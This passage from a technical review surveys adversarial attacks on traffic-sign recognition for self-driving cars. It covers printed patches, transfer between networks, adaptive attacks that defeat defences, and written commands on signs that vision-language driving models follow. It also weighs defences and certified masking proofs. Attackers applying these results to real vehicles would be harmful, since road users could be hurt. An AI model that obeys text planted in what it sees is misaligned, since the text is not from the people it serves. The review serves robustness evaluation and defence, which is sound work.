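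At 30 centimetres, the large optimised patches lowered the confidence score of 0.78 by 0.32 to 0.36. The plain white square lowered it by 0.27 and the black one by 0.23, so most of the effect came from covering the sign. At 60 centimetres, the black square lowered the score by 0.15, more than any of the optimised patches, which lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11. Optimisation mattered most for small patches at close range, which lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.22, while plain squares of that size did not lower it. These distances are very short for a road, even allowing for the small car.

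### Sign-specific and general networks

For years, many attack studies tested the same two classifiers, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones. When their results differed, the cause could have been the network or the signs. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore trained eight networks on both the American and German datasets. Three were designed for traffic signs: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN. CNN-STN contains a spatial transformer (unrelated to the vision transformer), which learns to straighten and crop the picture before the network classifies it. The other five were general image classifiers of similar or smaller size: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

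All eight models had similar accuracy on normal signs. Each correctly classified over 99 percent of the American signs and between 96 and 99.4 percent of the German ones. CNN-STN had or tied for the highest accuracy on both sets.

The researchers then designed two styles of targeted pattern for each network. The inconspicuous style used only white, grey and black, to look like dirt or graffiti, while the visible style had few restrictions. In digital tests, LISA-CNN was the easiest network to fool. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the general networks as a group were much less vulnerable than the sign-specific ones. They also report that MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both styles, while ResNet18 and EfficientNet were the most susceptible of the general networks. The digital results are a narrow basis for a ranking, however, because they come from individual pictures of a stop sign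 and a 30 limit.

For the physical test, the team printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the sign-specific networks this way. The table gives the targeted attack success rate in percent.

| Network | Trained on | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0 | 0 |
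| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0 | 100 |

The training data made as much difference as the network. The inconspicuous attack on LISA-CNN always worked when the network had trained on American signs from the LISA dataset, and almost never when it had trained on German ones. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller size of the LISA dataset. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks only on LISA-CNN trained with LISA images, so those results may overstate the danger to other models.

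Attacks on CNN-STN had a success rate of zero in three of the four tests and 100 percent in the fourth. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the design. The study digitally added shadows, patches of light and obstructions to signs from GTSRB and a second collection, PTSD, and compared sign-specific with general networks. Networks with spatial transformers held up best, particularly against the changes in lighting. Given the 100 percent in the table, however, this advantage may not hold against patterns designed using the network itself.

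Ji and colleagues compared four classifiers under their edge patches, using a Chinese dataset with 58 types of sign. They attacked 265 images, covering 53 types, that all four had classified correctly without a patch, so any later error was due to the patch. This selection also excluded the harder images, which at least one classifier had misclassified.

GTSRB-CNN had a clean accuracy of 98.4 percent and misread up to 84 percent of the patched signs. ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of 98.1 percent and misread up to 80 percent. MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 had clean accuracies of 96.8 and 99.4 percent, and each misread up to about 90 percent. With 265 images, the margin of error on each misreading rate is roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether GTSRB-CNN or ResNet50 was more robust. The sign-specific network did no worse here than the general ones, unlike in the digital results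 of Pavlitska and colleagues.

### Transformers

Most of the networks above are convolutional. They pass small filters over the image and build up from local details, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the image from the start. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, from August 2026, directly compares the two kinds. Its baseline models are two convolutional networks (the ResNets) and two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16), all trained only on normal signs. Its table gives the percentage of signs read correctly. The light attack imitates sunlight or headlights falling on the sign, and RP2 is the printed pattern described earlier.

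| Model | Signs | Normal | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-34 | GTSRB | 96.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 55.3 |
| Swin-T | GTSRB | 99.5 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | GTSRB | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-18 | LISA | 99.3 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-34 | LISA | 98.6 | 42.3 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| Swin-T | LISA | 98.7 | 40.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
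| ViT-B/16 | LISA | 98.9 | 43.3 | 60.2 | 43.6 |

On German signs, the transformers did better than the ResNets against shadows and RP2, but not against light. They had no such advantage on American signs, where ViT-B/16 had the lowest score against RP2. No model was best in every column, so almost any of them could have come out best in a comparison that used only one kind of attack.

The researchers designed every attack against one of two fixed convolutional classifiers and left attacks designed against the tested models to future work. The results may therefore overstate the transformers' robustness. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), attacks do not transfer easily between convolutional networks and vision transformers, because convolutional networks depend more on local texture. The review adds that early claims that transformers were more robust often came from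 comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

When Irshad and colleagues optimised their simulated wear on each classifier separately, it fooled convolutional networks only slightly more often than transformers. On one collection of signs, the average success rate was 92 percent for five convolutional networks and 90 percent for three transformers. On the other, the rates were 95 and 90 percent. Damage designed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, also transferred to the transformers. On the first collection, it fooled the three transformers in 66 to 72 percent of cases, about as often as it fooled most of the other convolutional networks.

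The evidence on detectors comes from objects other than signs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes patches designed using only a detector's output scores. The patches strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially reduced those by YOLOS, a transformer.

### Vision-language models

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six vision-language models on German road signs. Without further training, the models identified between 1 and 31 percent of the signs, far too few for use in a car. After training on the task, they identified 88 to 99 percent of normal signs and 80 to 87 percent of signs with computed shadows. The study's two ordinary classifiers identified 56 and 23 percent of the shadowed signs.

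The drop in accuracy from clean to shadowed signs is a poor way to rank these models. MobileVLM lost the least, 8.6 points, but it had the lowest accuracy on both clean signs and shadowed ones (79.6 percent). NVILA-8B lost 13 points but was still 86 percent accurate on shadowed signs. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of under 8 percent, includes lane centring and vehicle detection. For signs alone, the models lost between 9 and 16 points.

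None of the models had seen the shadows in training, but a harder test would also optimise the shadows against each vision-language model. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an attack built for such models, though not involving signs, that succeeded 78 percent of the time at 5 metres and 56 percent at 10 metres. The written commands that Burbano and colleagues put on signs worked because the models could read them. No shadow test would find this weakness, which ordinary sign classifiers don't have.

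The models also differ in speed. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor. NVILA took 80, which is within the 100 milliseconds that MohajerAnsari and colleagues give as a typical limit for perception, but the processors in cars are usually less powerful.

### Weak and badly matched attacks

Testers can measure robust accuracy only against the attacks they try. Adding a stronger attack can lower the score but never raise it, so every published figure is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. A model may therefore score well because the attacks were weak.

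Stopping the optimisation of an attack too early can make a model look more robust than it is. Over 100 rounds of training, the success rate of Ji and colleagues' edge patches ranged from 31 to 84 percent for those designed for GTSRB-CNN and from 44 to 80 percent for those designed for ResNet50. GTSRB-CNN is therefore the more robust of the two by the lowest figures but the less robust by the highest. The curves for ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 were still rising at the end, so even the final figures may overstate those models' robustness. A tester should continue until more rounds make no difference, then start again from different random patterns in case the first search got stuck.

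An attack that works digitally can also fail when printed. Pavlitska and colleagues made patterns in two styles for CNN-STN on American signs. Both styles fooled the network digitally but were almost invisible, and neither worked in front of a camera. The zeros in their table may therefore be due to the camera not picking up the faint patterns, and a bolder pattern might have produced a very different score.

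The largest distortions come from testing a model with patterns designed on another one. Data from Irshad and colleagues, who designed damage on each of eight classifiers and tried it on the other seven, show how much this matters. The table gives the results for the first collection of signs. The first column of figures is the percentage of unaltered signs that each classifier misread, and the others are attack success rates in percent. The last column is the average over damage designed on the seven other classifiers.

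| Classifier | Unaltered signs | Damage designed on it | Damage designed on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 96 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 86 | 30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13 | 95 | 59 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 9 | 94 | 56 |
| MobileNet | 5 | 91 | 55 |
| ViT-B | 9 | 86 | 49 |
| Swin-B | 17 | 91 | 58 |
| MaxViT | 17 | 92 | 60 |

ResNet-18 appears to be the most robust of the eight models under transferred damage, but it is the least robust under damage designed using it. The ranking changed less on the second collection, where ResNet-18 was the weakest model under its own attack and the second weakest under transferred attacks, while ViT-B was the strongest under both. A tester can't know in advance which situation applies.

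Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Ji and colleagues found that patches designed on the other three classifiers rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN, while patches designed on GTSRB-CNN fooled the others in 43 to 52 percent of cases even when printed. A comparison that used only ResNet18 as the surrogate would have made GTSRB-CNN look safe.

Transferred attacks still belong in a comparison, because they are the realistic threat to commercial cars. Their success rate estimates how often an outsider could fool the model using the surrogates tried so far. The success rate of attacks designed on the model itself estimates how often an attacker could fool it if its parameters leaked or somebody found a closer surrogate. The two rates can differ by a factor of three or more, as they do for ResNet-18, so a useful report gives both and names the surrogate.

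## Defences and mathematical guarantees

Most of the models compared above had no added protection against altered signs. Developers can add it by retraining the model, by cleaning each image before the model processes it, or by comparing several views of the same sign. Every method reduces accuracy on normal signs, takes more time or requires extra equipment, and many fail once an attacker knows how they work. Some newer defences come with a mathematical proof that holds whatever the attacker knows, but it covers only a narrow class of alterations.

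### Training on adversarial signs

Adversarial training adds altered signs, with their correct labels, to the images from which a network learns. In the standard version, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E[ max ℓ( f_θ(a(x)), y ) ], with the maximum taken over every alteration a in a chosen set

Here ℓ is the training loss, which is high when the network's answer for picture x differs from the correct label y. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network and training it on the resulting pictures. If each attack takes ten rounds, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained normally.

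A network trained on one set of alterations may gain little protection against others. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a face-recognition network trained on rectangular adversarial patches. Its accuracy on normal faces was 79.6 percent, against 88.9 percent for the ordinary network, and patches made by four other methods still prevented recognition in 67 to 96 percent of attempts. A sign-recognition network has far fewer categories to tell apart than a face-recognition network, so it might lose less accuracy.

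Repeating adversarial training helps only up to a point. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers trained a YOLOv10 detector on adversarial patches, designed new patches against the trained detector, and then trained it again. Later rounds produced more robust detectors but also more harmful patches, and the training only partly restored the detector's performance.

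### Finding and masking patches

Other defences search each image for a suspicious area and blur, cover or report it, without changing the network. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) blurs areas where the pixels change abruptly, because many computed patches look like coloured static. Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron look for unusually strong responses inside the network.

An early version of the CARLA-GeAR paper, *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2022), compares these methods on billboards and the back of a truck. Each method's detection score is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the ten scenes.

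| Model under attack | Task | Z-Mask | FPDA | HyperNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | Label every pixel | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| BiSeNet | Label every pixel | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Faster R-CNN | Find objects | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| RetinaNet | Find objects | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stereo R-CNN | Find objects in 3D | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| AdaBins | Estimate distance | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
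| GLPDepth | Estimate distance | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Results also varied greatly between scenes. With Faster R-CNN, Z-Mask scored 1.00 at three billboards and 0.50 at another. With GLPDepth, it scored zero at two billboards, which means it rated every clean image as more suspicious than every attacked one.

Masking the patch sometimes reduced the attack's effect and sometimes increased it. At one pair of billboards, the attack raised AdaBins's typical distance error from 13.4 to 27.0 metres. Z-Mask reduced it to 19.5 metres, while LGS left it at 26.1. At another billboard, the attack lowered Stereo R-CNN's average precision by 11.6 points, and the loss grew to 16.6 points with Z-Mask and 27.8 with LGS. Even the good results are provisional, because Nesti and colleagues left out attacks designed against the defences. They did so because their paper is mainly about the tool that generates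 the images.

In a larger comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on pictures of people with adversarial patches. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 31 out of 100, averaged over 11 detectors. Three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to 76 or 77. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car, while NutNet was among the fastest. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was the best at preventing attacks from succeeding, so tests should measure both whether the defence finds the patch and whether the detector then finds the object.

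These methods work less well against patterns that resemble ordinary artwork. When Ma and colleagues tested defences against DiffSign, most defences reduced the attack's success only partly, even at high strength. With NAPGuard, the detection rate for normal signs was 97 percent, but it seemed to give the least protection. Another defence, ContraNet, detected DiffSign's pictures only when they contained no text.

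*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to redraw the image, replacing the patch with harmless content without having to search for it. In the paper's tests, it protected against both hiding and appearing attacks better than earlier defences did. One risk is that the diffusion model could itself change a 30 to a 50 when redrawing a speed limit sign.

### Checking frames and cameras against each other

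A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so the system can classify the sign by majority vote. If the network misreads 30 percent of frames and the errors are independent, a vote over five frames is wrong only 16 percent of the time. If it misreads 60 percent of frames, however, the vote is wrong 68 percent of the time. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a sticker looks much the same from one frame to the next. Voting therefore works better against brief disturbances such as glare than against a pattern that fools the network throughout the approach.

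*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) combines voting across frames with a second camera. One camera has a 50-degree field of view and covers up to 50 metres, and the other has a 25-degree view and reaches 200 metres. The software simplifies the colours and filters out fine noise, then runs a YOLOv8 detector on both images. It keeps the answer from the camera whose detections are less uncertain and votes over five to seven frames.

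They tested the system on 100 one-second clips with digitally added rain, glare, dirt and adversarial patterns. The defence raised mAP by 9.6 points to 79.8 percent. The attack success rate, which here counts every missed or misread sign or traffic light, fell from 37.4 to 18.2 percent. Against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, it fell from 42.1 to 26.4 percent. They also printed signs and photographed them in 15 physical situations, too few to establish how the system would perform on a road.

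The vote delays each decision by 167 to 233 milliseconds, and a car at 95 km/h travels about 6 metres in 233 milliseconds. Extending the vote from 7 frames to 30 would add only half a point of mAP and would delay the decision by one second. In one passage, Joshi and colleagues attribute 12 percent of motorway errors to the delay, and in another they attribute 24 percent, so the share it causes is unclear.

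Choosing the more certain camera can also fail, because an adversarial sign can make a network confidently wrong, and the rule may then select the camera with the wrong reading. *AD²* (2026) instead trains a network to recognise attacks from pairs of successive images from three cameras. Its tests in CARLA used three attacks that disturb the camera images, but none that alters a sign. A sticker may be harder to detect this way because it is a real object that all the cameras see consistently.

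### Moving the viewpoint

Wu and colleagues' Embodied Active Defense (EAD) uses one network to update an estimate of the scene after each image and another to decide how to turn the camera for the next one. They tested it on 360 CARLA-GeAR scenes with adversarial billboards. Three kinds of attack lowered an undefended detector's mAP from 46.6 percent to between 30.6 and 34.2. With EAD, mAP was about 39 under all three, compared with 36 to 38 for LGS, and it stayed at 46.6 without an attack.

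Extra views help little unless the system uses them well. In the face-recognition tests, which used patches designed to work from several angles, 77 percent of attacks succeeded against averaging over random views, compared with 7 percent against EAD. Attackers also optimise altered signs for many distances and angles, so the extra views a car collects as it approaches may not be enough by themselves.

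*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the method to plan several views ahead. In one face-recognition test, attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded about 6 percent of the time. A car has less freedom to choose its views than these systems, because the road fixes its path and it has only a few seconds before it passes the sign. A camera that turns towards one sign may also miss something elsewhere.

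### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a defence g cleans the image before the network f processes it, the attacker optimises the altered image x′ against f(g(x′)) instead of f(x′). Against a filter that detects noisy areas, this tends to produce a smoother pattern. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, as in expectation over transformation.

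Defences can fail far more often under adaptive attacks than under standard ones. In Wu and colleagues' face-recognition tests, one standard attack succeeded 6.9 percent of the time against PatchZero, a defence that finds a patch and blanks it out. An adaptive attack succeeded 88.9 percent of the time, and training PatchZero on adversarial patches lowered that rate only to 69.4 percent. Against EAD, the same standard attack had a success rate of zero, while an adaptive attack succeeded 22.1 percent of the time.

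The standard attack targeted the undefended network, so the 6.9 percent measures only how well that attack transfers to the defended system. Testing a defence without adaptive attacks therefore shows little more than whether it resists attackers who do not know about it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences, although some defences, including those with complex or random components, resisted them better. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one printed outfit defeated several defences for person detectors in the physical world.

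Some defences mainly make attacks harder to compute. Joshi and colleagues' software divides the network's raw scores by three before converting them to probabilities, which never changes which label has the highest score. The division weakens the signal that a white-box attacker uses to improve the attack pattern. Joshi and colleagues measured a reduction of about 40 percent, but an attacker can leave out the division while designing the pattern.

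Surviving an adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. Wu and colleagues approximated the effect of a patch through EAD's whole series of views, because calculating it exactly would have needed too much memory. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

### A proof by masking

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no alteration to a particular image within a stated limit can change a model's output, and it is used instead of searching for stronger attacks. It is different from official security certification, which is an authority's finding about a vehicle or its maker.

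In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) describe a defence of this kind for classifiers. They assume that the attacker can place one square patch, up to a known size, anywhere in the picture. The attacker may know everything about the defence and choose every pixel inside the patch, but cannot change any pixel outside it.

The defence covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, placed so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide and the patch 5. Masks 9 pixels wide, placed at intervals of 5 pixels or less, are enough. The first covers pixels 0 to 8 and the second covers pixels 5 to 13, so a patch that starts at pixel 4 fits inside the first and one that starts at pixel 5 fits inside the second. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks. The defence then works as follows:

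1. It classifies the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If all these two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier reads the unaltered sign correctly under every possible pair of masks. If someone adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The picture is then identical to the unaltered sign with that mask, so the classifier gives the correct answer. The 36 answers therefore cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority answer fails in step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes step 2, because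 once the first mask has hidden the patch, every second mask also gives the correct answer. Step 3 therefore never returns a wrong answer either.

To certify a picture, a tester only has to check the unaltered version under all pairs of masks. With 36 masks there are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, and adding the 36 single masks makes 666 checks. The share of test pictures that pass, called the certified accuracy, is a lower limit on robust accuracy for those pictures, while a test with actual attacks gives an upper limit. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent and a certified accuracy of 62.1 percent against a patch covering 2 percent of the picture.

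Road signs are harder to defend because a mask can hide the number or symbol. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 German signs from GTSRB. With a small convolutional network, masks at the edge of the picture caused errors on about 3 percent of signs, and masks over the centre on 50 to 59 percent. None of the 651 speed limit signs passed, because a 30, a 50 and an 80 look the same without their digits.

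They then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of masks, favouring masks near the centre. The table gives the percentage of signs read correctly, except in the "Certified" column, which gives certified accuracy. The patches cover 2.4 percent of the picture.

| Network and training | Normal, no defence | Normal, defended | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
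| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, with masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The training made the guarantee far more useful, but clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points overall, from 99.2 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 93.7 percent for the defended one. The patches in the last two columns were digital, and the researchers designed them against the undefended networks. An adaptive attack could therefore lower the 85.7 percent, though not below 60.0 percent. If one classification took 2 milliseconds and the car ran them one after another, the defence would take 72 milliseconds on a picture that gets the same label under every mask, and 1.3 seconds in the worst case.

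### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee does not cover patches larger than the assumed size or two separate stickers, including the RP2 design on the stop sign described earlier. If a 75 cm sign fills the picture from edge to edge, a patch covering 2.4 percent of the picture is a square about 12 cm wide. Xiang and colleagues show how to extend the method to other shapes and to two patches, but a classifier must then handle more or larger masks. *CertMask* (2025), a newer masking defence, also assumes small patches, covering 1 to 3 percent of an ImageNet picture.

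Changes to the whole sign are also excluded, because no mask can remove a projected pattern, a broad shadow, infrared light or a full-size poster without removing the sign too. Even a small sticker can break the assumption if it casts a shadow on the rest of the sign, or if the camera adjusts its exposure and changes pixels elsewhere in the picture.

The proof also starts from an unaltered picture with a known label, but a car on the road has no known label and may receive a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a patch on a certified picture fools the undefended classifier, the patched picture cannot pass the usual masking check. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but the car cannot verify that the label is guaranteed. MRCert uses up to four masks at once to certify some patched pictures directly. It certified 35.1 percent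 of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, but it still assumes that the attacker added only one patch.

It is easier to guarantee that a system will detect a patch than that it will classify the sign correctly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, which warns of a possible patch without trying to recover the label. In tests that included GTSRB, it certified almost every image that the network classified correctly. The car still needs a way to respond to warnings, and an attacker could place patches just to trigger them.

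These classifier proofs all assume that the car has already found and cropped the sign. To protect detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image along horizontal and vertical lines, hides one side of each line and searches the other. At least one of these partial images excludes the patch, and the software adds any objects found in the partial images to those found in the full image. This lowered performance on normal images by only about 1 percent. ObjectSeeker can certify two to six times as many objects as its predecessor, DetectorGuard, which certified about 30 percent of objects in one dataset and 10 percent in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object.

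ObjectSeeker guarantees that a box with the correct label will cover at least part of an object when an attacker uses a single patch to hide it from the detector. A small enough poster elsewhere in the scene counts as such a patch, so the proof can show that the poster will not make the detector miss a real stop sign. The proof does not cover cases where the detector reports the poster itself as a stop sign. ObjectSeeker could even add false signs that the full image would not have produced, because it keeps detections from partial images.

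## From a misread image to a wrong driving decision

A car approaching a stop sign may record a hundred or more images of it but makes only one decision, to stop or to drive on. If an attack fools the detector in half of those images, the car may still stop every time, or it may never stop. That depends on which images the detector gets wrong, how long the car keeps a detected sign in memory and how much distance it needs to brake.

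A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), that is about 20 metres with firm braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). A hiding attack has to work until the car is that close to the stop line. If the detector finds the sign any later, the car brakes but overshoots the line. An appearing attack only has to work long enough to make the car react.

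### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* and the hiding attack by Jia and colleagues. They then filmed each one at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often a detector found it in each five-metre stretch.

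They then drove a car in the SVL simulator and randomly deleted the stop sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. A tracker linked the remaining detections, and Baidu's Apollo planning software controlled the braking. Over the whole approach, the attacks hid the sign in up to 71 percent of frames, and in about 45 percent on average. Yet the car never ran an altered sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for a normal one.

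In each case, the tracker had picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance of it. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the YOLO v3 detector found the *Seeing isn't Believing* pattern in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the braking distance. Earlier designers had trained their patterns equally often on signs of every size, but an approaching sign stays small for a long time and then grows quickly. Because its width s in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, the number of frames in which it has a given width is proportional to 1/s². A sign is therefore about 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 80 pixels wide. The researchers chose training sizes in these proportions and left out distances at which the car could no longer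 stop in time.

The share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For the attack by Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, it rose from 0 to 100 percent, although the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 41 to 62 percent. The same pattern failed at 25 mph. At that speed the car needed only about 10 metres to stop, and the pattern hid the sign in 4 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres away. A smoother version succeeded in one run out of ten.

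The car's braking and tracking settings also changed the result. With gentle braking at 35 mph, the original version of this attack made the car run the sign in 20 percent of trials with Apollo's tracking settings and 50 percent with those of Autoware, another driving system. With firm braking, the attack never succeeded with either system's settings. A test of the detector alone would have given the same score in all four cases.

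A weakness of the simulation is that it deletes detections independently in each frame, while real misses tend to come in runs. The order of the misses matters as well as their number, because Apollo's settings require four detections in a row to start tracking an object and six misses in a row to drop it.

### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested cars on the market in the study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They chose the same three attacks because each had already transferred between academic detectors in physical tests. They designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the resulting designs.

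The researchers tested four production vehicles from leading brands in the American market. To protect the makers, they published a list of five models that includes one they did not test. In each run, they drove towards the altered sign and watched the driver's display. They counted the attack as successful if the display did not show the correct sign.

There were 30 combinations of vehicle, sign type, attack and surrogate, with three runs of each. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 in none, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported average transfer rates of 18.9 percent for RP2, 46.1 percent for *Seeing isn't Believing* and 89.8 percent for the attack by Jia and colleagues, or 51.6 percent overall. The two averages measure different things, since the older figures count frames on academic detectors and the new one counts whole encounters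 with commercial systems. (An encounter is one complete approach to a sign.)

Results also differed sharply between cars, which the average does not show. At least one commercial sign reader was more vulnerable to a transferred attack than the academic models, while most of the others resisted every attack. Jia and colleagues had fooled a production car in their study, but that result did not hold for production cars in general.

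Three runs are too few to estimate one combination's success rate reliably, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. The 28 unsuccessful combinations together give stronger evidence, since they failed in all 84 of their runs. If those runs were independent, the average success rate was probably below 4 percent.

The tests took place at only one site, in sunny weather and at 5 mph. A car at that speed takes over 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with about 2 seconds at 35 mph, so the sign reader had far more chances to correct a mistake. The display shows only what the car recognised, which may differ from what it would have done. An attacker who owned one of these cars could keep adjusting a pattern until it worked, instead of relying on two surrogates.

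### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues discovered spatial memorisation, the long-lasting sign memory described earlier, while investigating why so many attacks failed. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid the sign and waited 60 seconds. In three of the four vehicles, the stop sign was still on the display, long after an ordinary tracker would have dropped it. The researchers concluded that these cars store a sign's type and location until they have finished reacting to it.

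Hiding attacks are harder and appearing attacks are easier when the car stores the signs it detects. Suppose an attack fails in every frame during the first half of the approach and succeeds in every frame during the second, for an average success rate of 50 percent per frame. A hiding attack with this pattern fails in every encounter, because the car detects the real sign in the first half and keeps it in memory. An appearing attack with the same pattern always succeeds, because the car detects the false sign in the second half and stores it.

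### Scoring a whole encounter

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Both estimate the chance that an attack succeeds over a whole encounter with a car that has spatial memorisation. They use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The distance at which the detector can first find a normal sign |
| v | The car's speed |
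| t | The time a detection must last before the car memorises the sign |
| m | The number of memory segments in the approach |
| fⱼ | The attack's success rate in segment j |

The car covers a distance of vt in the time it needs to memorise a sign, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) segments. A hiding attack must succeed in every one of them, because a single failure puts the sign in memory. If the segments are independent, the chance of this is the product of the success rates:

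SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An appearing attack needs only one success. The chance that it fails in every segment is the product of the failure rates, so

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can detect a sign from 30 metres reaches it in three seconds. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, the approach has three segments. If an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time in each segment, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all three, works in 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of encounters. An appearing attack, which needs to succeed in only one, works in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent.

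If hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rate in each segment, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because hiding must succeed in every segment while appearing needs only one. The gap is widest when the rate is 50 percent. With two segments, hiding then succeeds in 25 percent of encounters and appearing in 75 percent. With five, the figures are 3 and 97 percent. Wang and colleagues consider two to five segments realistic, since a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars they tested could memorise it within one second.

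In practice, researchers measure success over fixed distances, such as every five metres, which rarely match the memory segments. If there are n such ranges, each contains m/n segments, so the formulas raise each range's rate to the power m/n before multiplying:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

The formulas also give a rough idea of how much the low speed affected the tests on production cars. At 5 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about 13 one-second segments, and a hiding attack with an 80 percent chance of success in each would succeed in only 5 percent of encounters. At 35 mph, the approach contains about two segments, and the same attack would succeed in 65 percent of encounters. The 6.67 percent result may therefore understate the danger of hiding attacks at normal speeds.

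### Are the segments independent?

Multiplying the rates is valid only if success in one segment is independent of success in the next. That is unlikely, for the same reason that a vote across frames gives limited protection against stickers. An attack will tend to work in every segment or fail in every segment, depending on whether it suits the particular car.

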